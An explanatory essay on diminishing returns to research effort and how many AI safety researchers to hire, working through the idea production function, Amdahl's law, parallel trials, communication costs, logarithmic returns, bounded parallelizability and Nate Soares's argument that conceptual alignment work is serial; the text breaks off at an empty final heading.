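# Diminishing returns to research effort and the number of AI safety researchers

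## What diminishing returns to research means

Diminishing returns to research means that when a field adds researchers, its progress speeds up by a smaller proportion than its headcount grows. Growth economists put the idea into equations in the 1990s to explain how rich countries could employ more and more scientists without their economies growing faster. It applies just as directly to AI safety research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, to understand what goes on inside those systems, and to test them for dangerous behaviour. Anyone deciding how many safety researchers to hire has to consider how much sooner twice as many would solve the problems.

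For a lot of ordinary work, twice as many workers would finish in half the time. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains why research is different. Twice the labour, land and machinery can always produce at least twice the goods, because the added inputs can repeat what the existing ones do. A research team that repeats another team's work produces the same paper again, which has little use except as a check. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be divided into different useful tasks that people can do at the same time and then combine.

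### Four claims in one phrase

That argument concerns duplication, where people working at the same time find some of the same things. Economists call this "stepping on toes." The loss depends on how many people are working now and how well they spread out across problems. A new hire therefore adds less on a crowded problem than on a neglected one, and a funder who can wait gets more from a small team over many years than from a large team over a few.

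A different claim is that each further advance gets harder because researchers find the easy results early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this "fishing out" effect from stepping on toes. Fishing out depends on how much progress the field has already made, not on its current size. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort was rising while output per researcher was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. A field in that position has to keep hiring just to maintain its percentage rate of progress. But this is no reason to delay hiring, because a hard problem will be just as hard in five years unless somebody works on it in the meantime.

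Some research steps also have to follow others. A team cannot design its next experiment until it has the result of the last one, and adding ten people does not make that result arrive sooner. When most of the work is serial in this way, starting early is worth more than having a large team. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* lists this "serial depth" among the reasons why the value of such work depends on when people do it.

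Finally, newcomers to a mature field have more to learn before they can contribute, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. A researcher hired today may add nothing for a year or two and will take up some of a senior colleague's time meanwhile, so hiring many people shortly before a deadline could slow the work down.

Research can get harder as it progresses, or it can gain little from extra researchers, and either can happen without the other. Screening a million chemical compounds splits easily among a thousand laboratories, but the hits may get rarer as the screening goes on. A long proof in which every lemma depends on the one before may get no harder towards the end, but a second mathematician can barely speed it up. Someone who says that safety research "has diminishing returns" could mean either situation. The first is a reason to keep hiring, whereas the second means the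 work should have started earlier.

### The idea production function

Economists express the duplication and difficulty claims in a single equation, the idea production function. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin from the version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. With a constant added and research effort written as S, it reads:

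dA/dt = α·S^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the field's level of progress, on whatever scale is used to measure it. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A is rising. S is research effort, the amount of research labour at a given time, usually measured in full-time researchers. The constant α converts effort into progress and sets the units.

The argument depends on the other two symbols. The parallel exponent λ (lambda) reflects duplication. At λ = 1, researchers don't duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, doubling their number less than doubles the speed. The difficulty exponent β (beta) reflects fishing out. At β = 0, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage growth indefinitely. If β is positive, that percentage falls as the field advances, and if β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

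λ is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output that follows from a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works through an example with an elasticity of one half. An AI company that halves the share of computing power it gives to capability research slows that research to about 71 per cent of its former pace, and not to 50. (The input there is computing power, so the figure is no guide to headcount.) Read in the other direction, doubling S multiplies the current rate of progress by 2^λ, which is 1.41 when λ is 0.5.

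| λ | Speed with twice the effort | Speed with ten times the effort | Effort needed to double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0× | 10× | 2× |
| 0.75 | 1.7× | 5.6× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 4× |
| 0.25 | 1.2× | 1.8× | 16× |

The last column is the sobering one for a recruiter. At λ = 0.5 a field has to quadruple to double its speed.

Over longer periods β comes in as well. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of the field, g_A = α·S^λ·A^(−β). Rising effort pushes this rate up and a rising level of A drags it down. If effort grows at the rate g_S, the push is worth λ·g_S and the drag β·g_A, and growth settles where the two are equal:

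g_A = λ·g_S/β

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives figures for this for the economy as a whole. With research effort growing at 4 per cent a year, λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year. If effort stops growing, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, although A itself keeps rising.

With those same values, a single doubling of staff immediately raises the rate of progress by 68 per cent. The field then works through the easier ideas sooner, and growth falls back to its old steady rate. The level of technology remains about 24 per cent higher than it would have been, since the lasting gain is a factor of 2^(λ/β). The ratio λ/β is called "returns to research", a usage that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes from Bloom and colleagues. It is the long-run percentage gain in A from one per cent more cumulative effort.

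The ratio λ/β is much easier to estimate than λ or β separately. Cunningham and colleagues show that in a steadily growing field it equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort, so two historical growth rates are enough to estimate it. However, very different fields can have the same ratio. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2 would have the same long-run record as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, but doubling the staff would double the speed of the first and raise the speed of the second by only 41 per cent. Someone hiring for the next few years needs to know λ, which can't be estimated from a long-run record alone.

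Counting only researchers in S leaves out the chips that modern AI research also needs. Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI assistants into one measure of effort. They show that in a laboratory that spends efficiently, the elasticity of this combined effort to any one input equals that input's share of spending. If salaries made up a third of a safety team's budget, one per cent more researchers with the same chips would add only about a third of a per cent to effort, and λ would then shrink the gain further. The table above describes a doubling of research effort, so doubling only the number of researchers would achieve less than it shows. A headcount also treats all researchers as equal, though they differ greatly in how much they produce.

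### Average and marginal returns

The average return is the field's total progress divided by the number of researchers, and the marginal return is the progress one more researcher would add. Under the equation, the marginal return is λ times the average, so with 1,000 researchers and λ at 0.5, the next recruit adds half as much as the average researcher. At the same λ, 500 researchers would progress at 71 per cent of the speed of 1,000, so the second 500 add the remaining 29 per cent.

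A researcher's marginal contribution is easy to confuse with the average contribution. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* took a 10 per cent chance that the alignment research community averts a disaster that would otherwise happen, and divided it by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average. A newcomer would add less, because a field of 500 would surely have much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 has. The commenter suggested counting in doublings instead, with each doubling of cumulative, quality-adjusted effort removing perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining risk. A correction was then added to the post, based on a guess about the effect of halving the field.

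Another commenter in the same thread doubted that anyone could write down such a curve for talent, since it might have bends and even stretches where returns increase. For example, an exceptional researcher might have no hope of solving the problem alone but a fair chance with a whole organisation working on the same agenda, in which case the hundredth colleague could matter more than the second. This is a good objection to any smooth formula with a single exponent, but it doesn't justify the simple division, because such a curve gives no reason to expect the average and marginal returns to be equal.

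### Faster progress and an earlier finish

If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff makes a field run 41 per cent faster, which cuts the time needed to solve a problem by 29 per cent. A problem that the present staff would solve in ten years would take 10/1.41, or 7.1 years, if the staff doubled today and headcount was otherwise constant. β drops out of this calculation because the ten-year figure already includes its effect.

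Even 7.1 years is optimistic. If the recruits need two years of training before they contribute anything, the field works at the old speed until then and finishes after 7.7 years. If the field was going to grow by about 20 per cent a year anyway, people who joined later would have done much of the work in the original ten-year plan, so doubling the staff at every date brings the finish forward only to about eight years. Any serial work that extra people cannot shorten reduces the saving further.

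How much these differences matter depends on when the answer is needed. In every case above, the answer would arrive in time if dangerous systems were nine years away, but too late if they were seven years away. With only seven years, the doubling's sole benefit would be whatever a partly solved problem is worth.

### Where safety research fits the equation badly

This arithmetic assumes that A measures something real, as it does in the fields where economists have used the equation. For AI algorithms, Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, and one simple version of that measure improved about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Safety research has no agreed equivalent. A count of papers measures activity, and scores on a safety test may rise even if the danger is unchanged.

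Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, proposes measuring the output of safety research in halvings of hazard, where hazard is the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In the paper's worked scenario, the most capable system would, without protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as a regulator allows. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard 5.8 times, which takes about 17 months if a company devotes all its computing power to it. This unit fits the equation, but nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in it, as Gan says, and the scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that safety knowledge grows with the share of computing power devoted to it, and has no separate term for the number of researchers.

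The missing unit is a bigger problem for β than for λ. Suppose two people agree on which state of the field is further along but use different scales, one recording A and the other A². For the same history, the second scale gives a difficulty exponent, β, half as large. Both scales give the same λ, because it concerns only how much sooner a larger staff gets from one given state to another. A claim about how fast safety problems are getting harder therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a scale, whereas the claim that twice as many people would make progress 1.4 times as fast is meaningful without one. Testing the second claim would still require milestones that everyone recognises, and safety research has few of those.

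The equation also has no endpoint, which suits economic growth, where each further one per cent is worth having. Safety research may instead be a job that can be completed, with little value in further progress afterwards. Gan assumes an endpoint of this kind, since the danger in the model ceases once AI reaches a fixed maximum level of capability. Partial progress still has value in that model, because each halving of hazard protects every later system. On a harsher view, a half-finished solution protects nobody, and extra researchers matter only if they get the work done before a deadline that would otherwise be missed.

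Each generation of AI systems may also bring new safety problems, so that the research never ends. In that case, the steady-growth formula is the relevant part of the theory. Safety would have to improve every year as fast as the systems become more dangerous. Doubling the staff once would raise the growth rate of safety only temporarily, so keeping up would require a workforce that keeps growing.

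## Models of how far research can be divided among more people

The exponent λ measures how much faster a field progresses with more people, but it doesn't explain why doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed. Five models each offer a different explanation: some steps can't start until others finish, different approaches can fail together, communication takes time, the difficulty of problems is unknown, and there are too few tools for dividing the work. Most of the models give similar estimates of how much a second researcher adds to a project but very different estimates for the two-hundredth.

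### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl set out the simplest of these models in 1967, in a four-page paper about parallel processors. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on how far AI could speed up professional work, rests on the ceiling that follows from it. Let f be the share of a job that people can do at the same time, and N the number of people. The remaining share, 1−f, takes as long as it ever did, while the parallelizable share takes one Nth of its former time:

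speed-up = 1/((1−f) + f/N)

If a project would take one researcher 100 months, and ten of those months go to steps that must be done one after another, then f is 0.9. Ten researchers would finish it in 19 months, which is 5.3 times as fast, and a hundred would finish it in 10.9 months, which is 9.2 times as fast. No number of researchers could finish it in less than ten months, which is the project's calendar-time floor.

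When a project is already close to its shortest possible duration, hiring more researchers saves little time. Going from 100 researchers to 200 brings the finish forward by about two weeks, whereas halving the length of the serial steps brings it forward by five months. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which asks how one could tell when a project like the Manhattan Project could build human-level AI, gives an example of a serial step: training a system that has to learn in real time in the physical world. More money cannot speed up that training. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some computations also need their steps done in sequence, so extra chips do not always speed up purely digital work either.

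Amdahl's law is arithmetic, so any dispute is about its inputs. Nobody has measured f for safety research. The alignment researcher Nate Soares thinks that a large part of the conceptual work is serial.

The law also takes the size of the job as fixed. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, distinguish this case from one in which the time is fixed and the job can grow. If only the parallelizable part grows, N people complete (1−f) + f·N times as much work as one person in the same time. At f = 0.9, a hundred people do about 90 times as much. Safety testing may be like this, because a good test takes a while to design but more staff can then run it on more systems. Finding one method that makes a system reliably pursue its developers' goals looks more like the fixed job, to which the ceiling of ten applies.

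A less obvious assumption is that extra work on one part of the job cannot make up for a shortage of work on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) relaxes it for research in which AI does a share α of the tasks and people do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research capacity reaches a ceiling of

L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If people still do a tenth of the tasks and σ is close to 0, the ceiling is ten times L, the same as under Amdahl's law. At σ = 0.5 it is a hundred times L. A modest ability to work around the slow tasks therefore raises the ceiling tenfold, and arguments against hiring that rely on Amdahl's law need to account for this. The ceiling is also proportional to L, so once AI does everything else in abundance, doubling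 the number of people doing the remaining tasks would double research capacity.

### Parallel trials

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps are known. Researchers often don't know which approach will work, and a larger staff can then try several at once. If each of n independent approaches has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1−(1−p)^n. With p at 5 per cent, ten approaches give a 40 per cent chance and twenty give 64 per cent. The first approach adds five percentage points, the eleventh adds three and the twenty-first adds 1.8, because the more approaches there are, the more likely it is that one of the others would have succeeded anyway.

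The economist Richard Nelson worked through an example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells and extends. An air force wants a new fighter and does not know which design is good. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 60 per cent chance of revealing a poor one, which needs $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops a good design if it has found one and a poor one otherwise. Working out the averages for one to five prototypes gives:

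| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months |

The second prototype saves more money than it costs. Further prototypes raise the total cost but shorten the project, and if a month's delay costs the air force $1 million, three prototypes are best. Even an unlimited number could not bring the time below 40 months, because a good design still has to go through both stages.

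Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of waiting. The air force could build one prototype and start another only if the previous one disappoints, up to three in total. That costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months, which is about $10 million cheaper and 19 months slower than building three at once. Which plan is better depends on how long the air force can wait.

A mix of parallel and sequential work is often better than either alone. In one of Scherer's calculations, each approach has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the goal is a 95 per cent chance of at least one success within six rounds. The cheapest plan starts 6 approaches in the first round, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. It begins small because an early success makes the later rounds unnecessary. Waiting is more attractive if failures show researchers what to try next, while parallel work is more attractive if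 teams can learn from each other as they go or if a second success would add value, as a second independent safeguard on an AI system probably would.

All of this depends on the approaches being independent. If ten approaches all succeed or fail together, the chance of success stays at 5 per cent. Partial dependence is more realistic. Suppose that every team in a field relies on the same assumption, for instance that an AI model's written reasoning reveals its plans. Say the assumption has an even chance of being true, and each approach has a 10 per cent chance of working if it is. Each approach still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now 33 per cent rather than 40 with ten approaches, and 44 per cent rather than 64 with twenty. It cannot exceed 50 per cent however many are tried. After the first ten, an eleventh team adds 1.7 percentage points if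 it shares the assumption, and 3.4 if its approach has the same 5 per cent chance but does not depend on the assumption.

Scherer warns that a single organisation may run many trials that all lean towards its favourite technique. American authorities famously did the opposite in the wartime atomic bomb project, backing five ways of producing the explosive material and carrying four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifugal separation, one of the two that looked best in December 1941, proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant less than a year later.

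Scherer also has a simulation that amounts to a model of duplicated work. It treats each researcher's choice of project as a dart thrown at random at a board with 100 prizes of very unequal value, where a second hit on the same prize is worth nothing. With 100 throws, about 36 are duplicates. So 100 researchers who chose among 100 projects without consulting each other would leave more than a third of the projects untouched. By the same arithmetic, 50 researchers would cover about 40 projects and 200 would cover about 87. Doubling the researchers from 50 to 100 multiplies coverage by 1.6, and doubling them again multiplies it by 1.4. A shared list of who is working on what would prevent most of this duplication.

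### Communication costs

Keeping such a list takes time, as does any other coordination between colleagues. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that n people form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five people have 10 possible links between them, ten have 45, and a hundred have 4,950. The number of conversations therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of people available to do the work.

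If each link takes one per cent of both people's working week, ten people do the work of 9.1 and fifty do the work of 25.5. A hundred people spend 99 per cent of their time talking and do the work of one. Output peaks at about fifty people and falls with each further hire, whereas in the other models an extra researcher never reduces output. Brooks's best-known rule, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, describes this situation, though he called it an outrageous oversimplification.

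Few organisations with a hundred staff require everybody to talk to everybody. If the hundred work in ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495. If each link takes as much time as before, the hundred people now do the work of 90. This saving depends on how separable the problem is, because the work has to divide into ten pieces that hardly affect each other. A field is easier to divide than a laboratory, because researchers at different institutions mostly keep up by reading each other's papers. Brooks's formula is therefore a better argument against a safety team of 500 people on one project than against a field of 5,000. But groups that save time by not talking are also the most likely to duplicate each other's work, as in Scherer's dartboard model.

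### Logarithmic returns

Each formula above needs a number that nobody has for safety research, such as the share of the work that can be done in parallel, the chance that an approach works, or the time a conversation takes. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) asked how much one can work out without such numbers, in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a talk at All Souls College, Oxford, and in the essays that followed it.

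Cotton-Barratt treats a problem as having a threshold D. It stays completely unsolved until people have spent D resources on it, and then they have solved it. For a fusion reactor or a precise description of human values, we may not know D even to within a factor of ten. His rough test for this degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range should hold more than 30 per cent of the probability. He then simplifies by assuming that D is log-uniform, which means that every tenfold range between a lower limit x and an upper limit y is equally likely. The chance of solving the problem by the time total resources reach z is

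log(z/x)/log(y/x)

Suppose a problem will take between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years to solve, with each order of magnitude equally likely. Each doubling of total effort within that range adds log(2)/log(10,000), or about 7.5 percentage points, to the probability of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 adds as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so each additional researcher-year adds a hundredth as much in the second case.

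Past failure changes the odds of success because it rules out the lowest difficulties in the range. Suppose a field has spent 5,000 researcher-years without success and employs 1,000 people. Its chance of success in the next year is log(6,000/5,000)/log(100,000/5,000), or 6.1 per cent. With 2,000 people it would be 11.2 per cent.

Doubling the staff nearly doubles the chance for that year, which should raise suspicion. The formula adds up researcher-years regardless of when people worked them, so 2,000 people for one year count for as much as 1,000 people for two. This is equivalent to setting λ to 1 in the idea production function. Logarithmic returns describe how hard the problem might be but not how well people can share it, so anyone who uses them to judge a hiring plan has to account for the loss from sharing separately. At λ = 0.5, the 2,000 people would do the work of about 1,400,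 and next year's chance would be 8.3 per cent.

The width of the range and its flat shape are both guesses, and the result depends on them. Each doubling adds 15 points if the range spans two orders of magnitude, but 5 if it spans six. If the shape is instead a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 1,000 researcher-years, with 95 per cent of the probability between 10 and 100,000, the doubling that starts at 10 researcher-years adds only 2 points, the one that starts at 1,000 adds 12, and the one that starts at 10,000 adds 6. Cotton-Barratt accepts an error of this size. He says that in his own example the flat shape is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. That is accurate enough for comparing a crowded problem with one that has a hundredth of the staff, but much too coarse for deciding whether to hire 50 people or 80.

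Sometimes people know enough about a problem to reject the log-uniform assumption. If a problem is certain to require 1,000 units of routine work in addition to the part nobody understands yet, the first few hundred units cannot solve it. Spending $2 million on a COVID vaccine instead of $1 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, however little anyone knew about virology. If a slow but certain method exists at 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps when resources reach that level. The log-uniform assumption also implies that a solution exists below the upper limit. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance that none does should start by reducing the gain from each doubling of resources from 7.5 percentage points to a little over 5.

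Cotton-Barratt argues that the total output of a field with many problems should be roughly logarithmic in the effort spent, for a related reason. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains about as many problems, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, then clearing each range takes about ten times as much effort as clearing the last and brings the same benefit. He checked this with a model of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, in which researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and so work on all of them equally. They have solved 58 problems after 1,000 units of effort and 81 after 2,000. Over that doubling, the value of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas strictly logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9.

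The logarithmic approximation is least accurate at the start and end of a field, which matters because AI safety is young. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found that the relation was logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. Under a square root, each doubling of the cumulative total gives 41 per cent more first-rate contributors, rather than the fixed number that a logarithm gives. As Cotton-Barratt says, a count of eminent people is a weak measure of progress, so this is only weak evidence that extra people contribute more in young fields than the logarithm implies.

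In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) derives the expected benefit of an extra dollar of funding for a field. He considers how the field's funding will develop, to allow for work that later recruits would have done anyway.

### Bounded parallelizability

In the idea production function, a big enough workforce can produce any speed of progress. Even at λ = 0.25, a field could go ten times as fast with 10,000 times the researchers. Phil Trammell considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), and gives the example of a company that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably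 over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once, but without one, adding engineers cannot remove the wait.

Amdahl's law gives the same verdict on the factory. What Trammell adds is that better tools can raise the ceiling. He calls these tools "parallelization technology", meaning whatever allows people to divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together. Effective research effort is then the smaller of two quantities, the raw research inputs and the amount that current parallelization technology can use:

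effective effort = min(research inputs, parallelization technology)

If a field's tools and institutions can use 1,000 researchers, going from 500 to 1,000 has its full effect and going from 1,000 to 2,000 has none. Beyond 1,000, progress depends on improving the tools. His example of such an improvement is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

Trammell's main concern is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI researchers write better algorithms, which allow more of them to run on the same chips. Whether the loop leads to an explosion depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs, the ceiling never limits research and the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technological frontier, the explosion still happens, but more slowly.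 If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

There are too many possible experiments for researchers to escape the ceiling by running them all at once and keeping the best result. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, and that storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they need earlier results to choose well.

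Copies of an AI model start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training, so Trammell expects that replacing human researchers with AI could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. But the copies also share biases. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. This is the shared-flaw problem from parallel trials, and it would affect a safety field that expanded mainly by running more copies of one model.

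Trammell believes that parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the number of human researchers, so that a lack of researchers was the tighter limit. If he is right, a safety field that grows at an ordinary pace is probably still below its ceiling, and the worry applies to sudden surges. He offers this as a judgment and says that hardly anyone has studied the question. The sharp corner in the formula also can't be literally true, because a real field consists of many projects that reach their limits at different sizes. The value of the next researcher should therefore fall gradually and not drop to zero at the 1,001st.

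Trammell proposes to find the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as reducing the cost of training the small language model NanoGPT, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, the additional agents will mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show whether that size can change. Fixing the time separates the loss from parallel work from the growing difficulty of the problem. His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests a less resource-intensive method, which is to check which past improvements to NanoGPT training depend on each other. Researchers could have found the independent ones at the same time, but probably had to find those that work only in combination one after another. This would yield something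 close to Amdahl's f for one small field. Teams of AI agents have already made the first kind of experiment practical, but progress on most safety problems is not easy to score, as a training cost is.

### Why a constant λ misleads

The table compares the models and shows how much the value of doubling the number of researchers depends on the starting number. It uses the same numbers as the examples above, except that Trammell's model has a ceiling of 50 researchers. For parallel trials, it assumes that researchers try new approaches in successive rounds until one works, so speed is proportional to the chance of success in each round.

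| Model | From 1 to 2 people | From 10 to 20 | From 100 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant λ of 0.5 | 1.41× | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| Amdahl's law, f = 0.9 | 1.82× | 1.31× | 1.04× |
| Parallel trials, p = 0.05 | 1.95× | 1.60× | 1.01× |
| Communication, 1% of the week per link | 1.98× | 1.78× | output falls to nothing |
| Trammell's ceiling at 50 | 2.00× | 2.00× | 1.00× |

If λ is constant, each doubling of the team multiplies its speed by the same factor. In the other models, λ starts near 1 and falls towards zero or below as the team grows. An estimate of λ from a team of one size can therefore be badly wrong for a team of another size. Suppose a research group follows Amdahl's law with f = 0.9. Growing from five people to ten would speed it up by 47 per cent, which implies a λ of 0.56. If its director extrapolated from this to a hundred people, they would expect the group to work 19 times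 as fast as a lone researcher. It would work only 9.2 times as fast, and could never exceed 10 times.

Estimates of λ from historical data can also mislead. Over several decades, a field gains researchers, but it also gains tools such as email, shared code and better instruments that help it divide its work. An estimate from such a period attributes some of the tools' effect to the added researchers, so it will be too high for a field that doubles in a single year with the tools it already has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly warns that forecasts of very fast progress are checked against historical growth of only a few per cent a year. It also expresses doubt that any number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius, a difference in ability that headcounts don't measure.

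The right next hire depends on which limit a team has reached. A team that spends much of its time waiting for training runs should look for an engineer who can shorten them. If everyone relies on the same assumption, a capable researcher who doubts it is worth about two more who accept it, on the figures used earlier. If meetings take up too much of the team's time, the new hire should join a separate team with its own problem, or the team should not hire at all. A field near Trammell's ceiling would gain more from someone who builds shared tools than from another person who needs them. Only a field well below all these limits can treat researchers as interchangeable and measure its capacity by counting them.

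## The argument that conceptual alignment work needs years rather than people

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, argued that adding researchers cannot speed up the hardest part of AI safety. His deliberately simple model supposes that aligning AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take one person five years each. The other 100 form four pieces, each of which takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it.

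If every piece can start today, four people take the long pieces and another 36 do the 180 five-year pieces, each finishing five in 25 years. Forty people therefore finish the whole job in 25 years, and adding more people would not make it faster. But the five-year pieces may have to wait until the theory is complete. In that case, four people work for 25 years, then 180 people work for five, and the job takes 30 years.

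| Researchers | All pieces can start now | Short pieces must wait for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 115 years |
| 20 | 50 years | 70 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 50 years |
| 90 | 25 years | 35 years |
| 180 | 25 years | 30 years |
| 1,000 | 25 years | 30 years |

In the middle column, doubling the staff halves the time the work takes, up to 40 people. Adding more people beyond that saves no time. Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at ten times if the serial tenth of the work were a single chain. Soares's serial tenth consists of four chains that can run in parallel, so the cap is forty times. If the four chains had to run one after another, the theory alone would take a century.

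Soares was addressing researchers who make AI more capable and justify it by the alignment progress they achieve along the way, not recruiters. If AGI is 26 years off and their work brings it forward by two years, each of the four long pieces will still need another year when it arrives, even if the same work completed the other 900 person-years. By the same arithmetic, once a field has its forty people, delaying AI by a year helps more than adding any number of recruits.

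The field already had more than forty people in 2022, but fewer than forty may have been doing the right things. Soares allows for this in a more realistic version. There, the 900 person-years take 1,800 people ten years, because only a tenth of them do the job correctly, and they do so only half the time. If theorists also spent only half their time on the right thing, they would need 50 years instead of 25.

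### Why theory might be serial

Soares thinks that results like Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) need somebody to withdraw for several years and rework the basic concepts. He also thinks that technical fields tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that people who built their careers on those concepts seldom replace them. Their students learn the techniques while still young enough to see the problem afresh. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many people work on it, and he regards even 25 years as fast.

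These two reasons imply very different waits. Einstein took about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, to get from his first idea to the final equations. A few years of solitary thought would be a problem for a field with little time, but the wait would be 25 years only if researchers had to wait for a new generation. Grothendieck also wasn't very solitary. Students and colleagues in his seminar near Paris worked out large parts of his programme during the 1960s, so other people could share much of the work once he had the central ideas.

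The argument about generations also fits a young field less well than an old one. If a field doubles every few years, most of its members are always newcomers, and hiring can bring in people with no stake in the existing concepts. Soares could answer that newcomers need years to master those concepts before they can see what is wrong with them.

He doesn't think all alignment work is like this. His rule of thumb is that research is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. At the extreme, he imagines a huge number of people studying the first human-level artificial mind, if tools let them see inside it, though he doubts the field will get that far. Work that needs a theory of what minds and goals are is among the hardest to divide. A lot of research falls in between. In interpretability, the study of what happens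 inside AI models, a large staff can examine thousands of components in parallel, but only after somebody has found a good way to describe a component.

### Replies to the model

Engineers have made unusually fast progress in wartime, when governments put thousands of people on one problem. Some critics take this to show that enough effort can overcome serial limits. Defenders of the model answer that an engineering programme needs a principle to start from, and that alignment researchers don't yet know what a solution would involve even in principle. I think the defenders are right, but the wartime example still applies to Soares's 900 person-years.

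Another reply is that safety may not need a deep theory. Testing and patching might keep each generation of AI safe enough to help with the next. Suppose a new generation appears every year and takes 300 person-years of such work, divisible into pieces of a few months each. A field of 300 keeps up, while a field of 150 falls a generation behind every two years. On this view, the number of researchers decides the outcome. However, this approach has to work every time and stay ahead of the systems. Soares expects a handful of years at best between the first fledgling AGI and systems far beyond it, whereas people who favor testing and patching usually expect a slower transition. That disagreement about the speed of AI progress matters more here than anything about research teams.

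The model also depends on someone being able to tell which pieces of work are the long ones. In practice, funders misjudge this, and researchers often learn which theoretical question to ask from the results of parallel work. A problem can also look indivisible merely because only two or three people have tried it. These objections weaken the case for moving everyone from experiments to theory, but the long pieces would still take just as long.

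A more damaging reply is that a larger field is more likely to include someone who picks a fruitful direction. Soares rules this out by giving each long piece a fixed length of 25 years. Suppose instead that a piece takes one person between 15 and 35 years, with every length equally likely, and that several people can attempt the same piece independently. Four people, with one on each piece, need 31 years on average, because they must wait for the slowest to finish. Forty people, with ten on each piece, need 18.7 years, and 400 need 15.4. The first 36 extra people therefore save about twelve years, and the next 360 save about three. They save time without dividing any piece, because the fastest of several attempts is usually much faster than a single attempt.

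Those savings disappear if the ten people all think alike. Some experienced alignment researchers say growth has had this effect. In their view, newcomers take up the best people's time, large groups push their members to conform, and the many new research groups have brought few new research agendas. Others blame the shortage of agendas on deference to senior figures, a habit the field could change without shrinking.

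### Proposals for dividing theory work

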